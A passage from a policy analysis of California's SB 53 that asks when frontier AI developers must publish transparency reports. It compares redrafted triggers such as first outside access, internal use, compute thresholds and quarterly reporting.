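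The possible penalty is small by comparison. Suppose a developer estimates a one in five chance that California's Attorney General learns of a late report, an even chance that he then sues, and an even chance that the court rejects the developer's reading. The chance of a penalty is one in twenty, so the expected penalty for a single violation is $50,000 at the $1 million maximum. The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $57,000 an hour. Legal costs and bad publicity probably matter more to most developers than the penalty does.

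Much early access is also hidden from the public. Anyone can see a chatbot go online, but a partner under a confidentiality agreement will not announce that it has a new model, and employees' use leaves no public trace. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes this point about internal use and traces the problem to product regulation, which assumes that a product's risks come from its use outside the company.

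An investigator can establish when access began more easily than why it was given. Account records, invoices and a partner's emails all show the date, and one of them may be enough. To show that an access programme was mainly for business rather than evaluation, the investigator has to weigh contracts, usage and internal plans, and the developer can point to real feedback from almost any partner as evidence of evaluation.

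When California's Department of Technology reviews which developers and models SB 53 covers, it must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The act has no such requirement for its definition of "deploy".

### Four possible redrafts

The example from the start of this reference, a developer with twenty partner companies, is useful for comparing the alternatives. Suppose its training run passes 10^26 operations on 10 January. Its staff begin using the model heavily on 1 February, a testing firm gets access on 1 March, the partners on 1 April and the public on 15 May.

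| Event that makes the report due | Due date | What the developer could report by then |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, if the partners count as users | 1 April | Its own tests and a month of outside testing |
| Deployment, if the partners count as evaluators | 15 May | Its own tests and ten weeks of outside testing |
| First access by any outsider | 1 March | Its own tests |
| First substantial internal use | 1 February | Its early tests |
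| Training passes 10^26 operations | 10 January | Compute used and tests planned |
| End of each quarter | 31 March | Its own tests and a month of outside testing |

The report could fall due when anyone outside the developer first gets access to the model, which would remove the argument about purpose. A restricted programme such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview would trigger the report on the first day, and so would an "experimental" launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Internal use would still go unreported, even if it lasted for months.

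The main drawback is that the developer would have to publish its report before outside evaluators could contribute to it. Google already uses a similar event, its "first external deployment", but for risk assessments rather than publication. In proposals published in December 2025, Anthropic supported the present arrangement, with developers publishing system cards at deployment and updating them if they substantially modified the model.

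The July 2025 draft of SB 53 contained a less burdensome option. It kept the exclusion for evaluators but required the report to give "the time and extent of predeployment access" for outside firms that assessed the model's risks, along with any limits on what they could disclose. The enacted act requires only a summary of how far such evaluators were involved. If legislators restored the requirement to give dates and applied it to every outsider with early access, a partner could compare the published date with its own records. The developer would have to add a few lines to a report it must already produce.

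A report due at **first substantial internal use** would cover the weeks or months before any customer has access, and models that the developer uses but never sells. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both tied duties to internal use. EU lawmakers could extend "putting into service" from AI systems to models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) already reads that term as referring to internal deployment.

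Internal versions change quickly because the developer doesn't have to settle on one for a sales launch, so a report could be out of date within weeks. "Substantial" would cause the same disputes as "extensively" unless the law replaced it with a number, such as 100 employees using the model in one week. A developer could still stay under that threshold by limiting use to 99 employees, but an auditor could check the count in the logs.

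Publication would also reveal to thieves and competitors what a company has on its servers. SB 53's drafters accepted that concern. The July 2025 text required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, whereas the final act keeps summaries confidential because the details could threaten public safety. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July bill as a whole, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. On 22 August 2026, however, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, before any release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. That requirement would not by itself make a public report due any earlier.

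**Reaching a threshold.** A developer cannot postpone reaching a compute threshold by renaming a release or choosing its customers, and it can predict the date. The EU already uses a compute threshold to trigger notification. But a report due on that date would describe an unfinished model that nobody has tested properly, so requiring a description of planned tests would make more sense.

SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols but vetoed the bill, objecting that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, likewise favors disclosure over prescriptive rules because the technology changes faster than the rules can. A fixed compute figure in a statute is open to that criticism.

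A capability threshold, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon, would follow the risk more closely. But the developer could then postpone the report by postponing the relevant test. In July 2025 a California committee proposed that developers disclose when a model exceeded their own capability thresholds. The final act requires large developers to describe such thresholds in their frameworks and to summarise the results of their assessments at deployment, but it does not make crossing a threshold a trigger.

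If reports were due at fixed intervals, the deadline would not depend on how a developer interprets its own conduct, and anyone could see when a public report was missing. The rule would cover previews, partner programmes, internal use and shelved models. But a model could be on sale for some time before the next report. With quarterly reports and launches spread evenly through the year, the average wait would be about six and a half weeks.

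Regular reports also cost money in quarters when nothing has changed, and critics already consider SB 53 too burdensome, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Public reports also carry a legal risk. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is challenging a separate California law on training data, arguing among other things that it compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague. A broad free-speech ruling for the company could threaten the transparency rules in all three states, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, while a ruling on vagueness would probably threaten them less.

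California could require its regular summaries of internal risks every three months. It could also require large developers to list in them every frontier model they use or supply, with the dates on which staff, testers and partners first got access. The list would be confidential and could fit on one page. The transparency report would still be due at deployment, and the Attorney General could compare its dates with those on the list.
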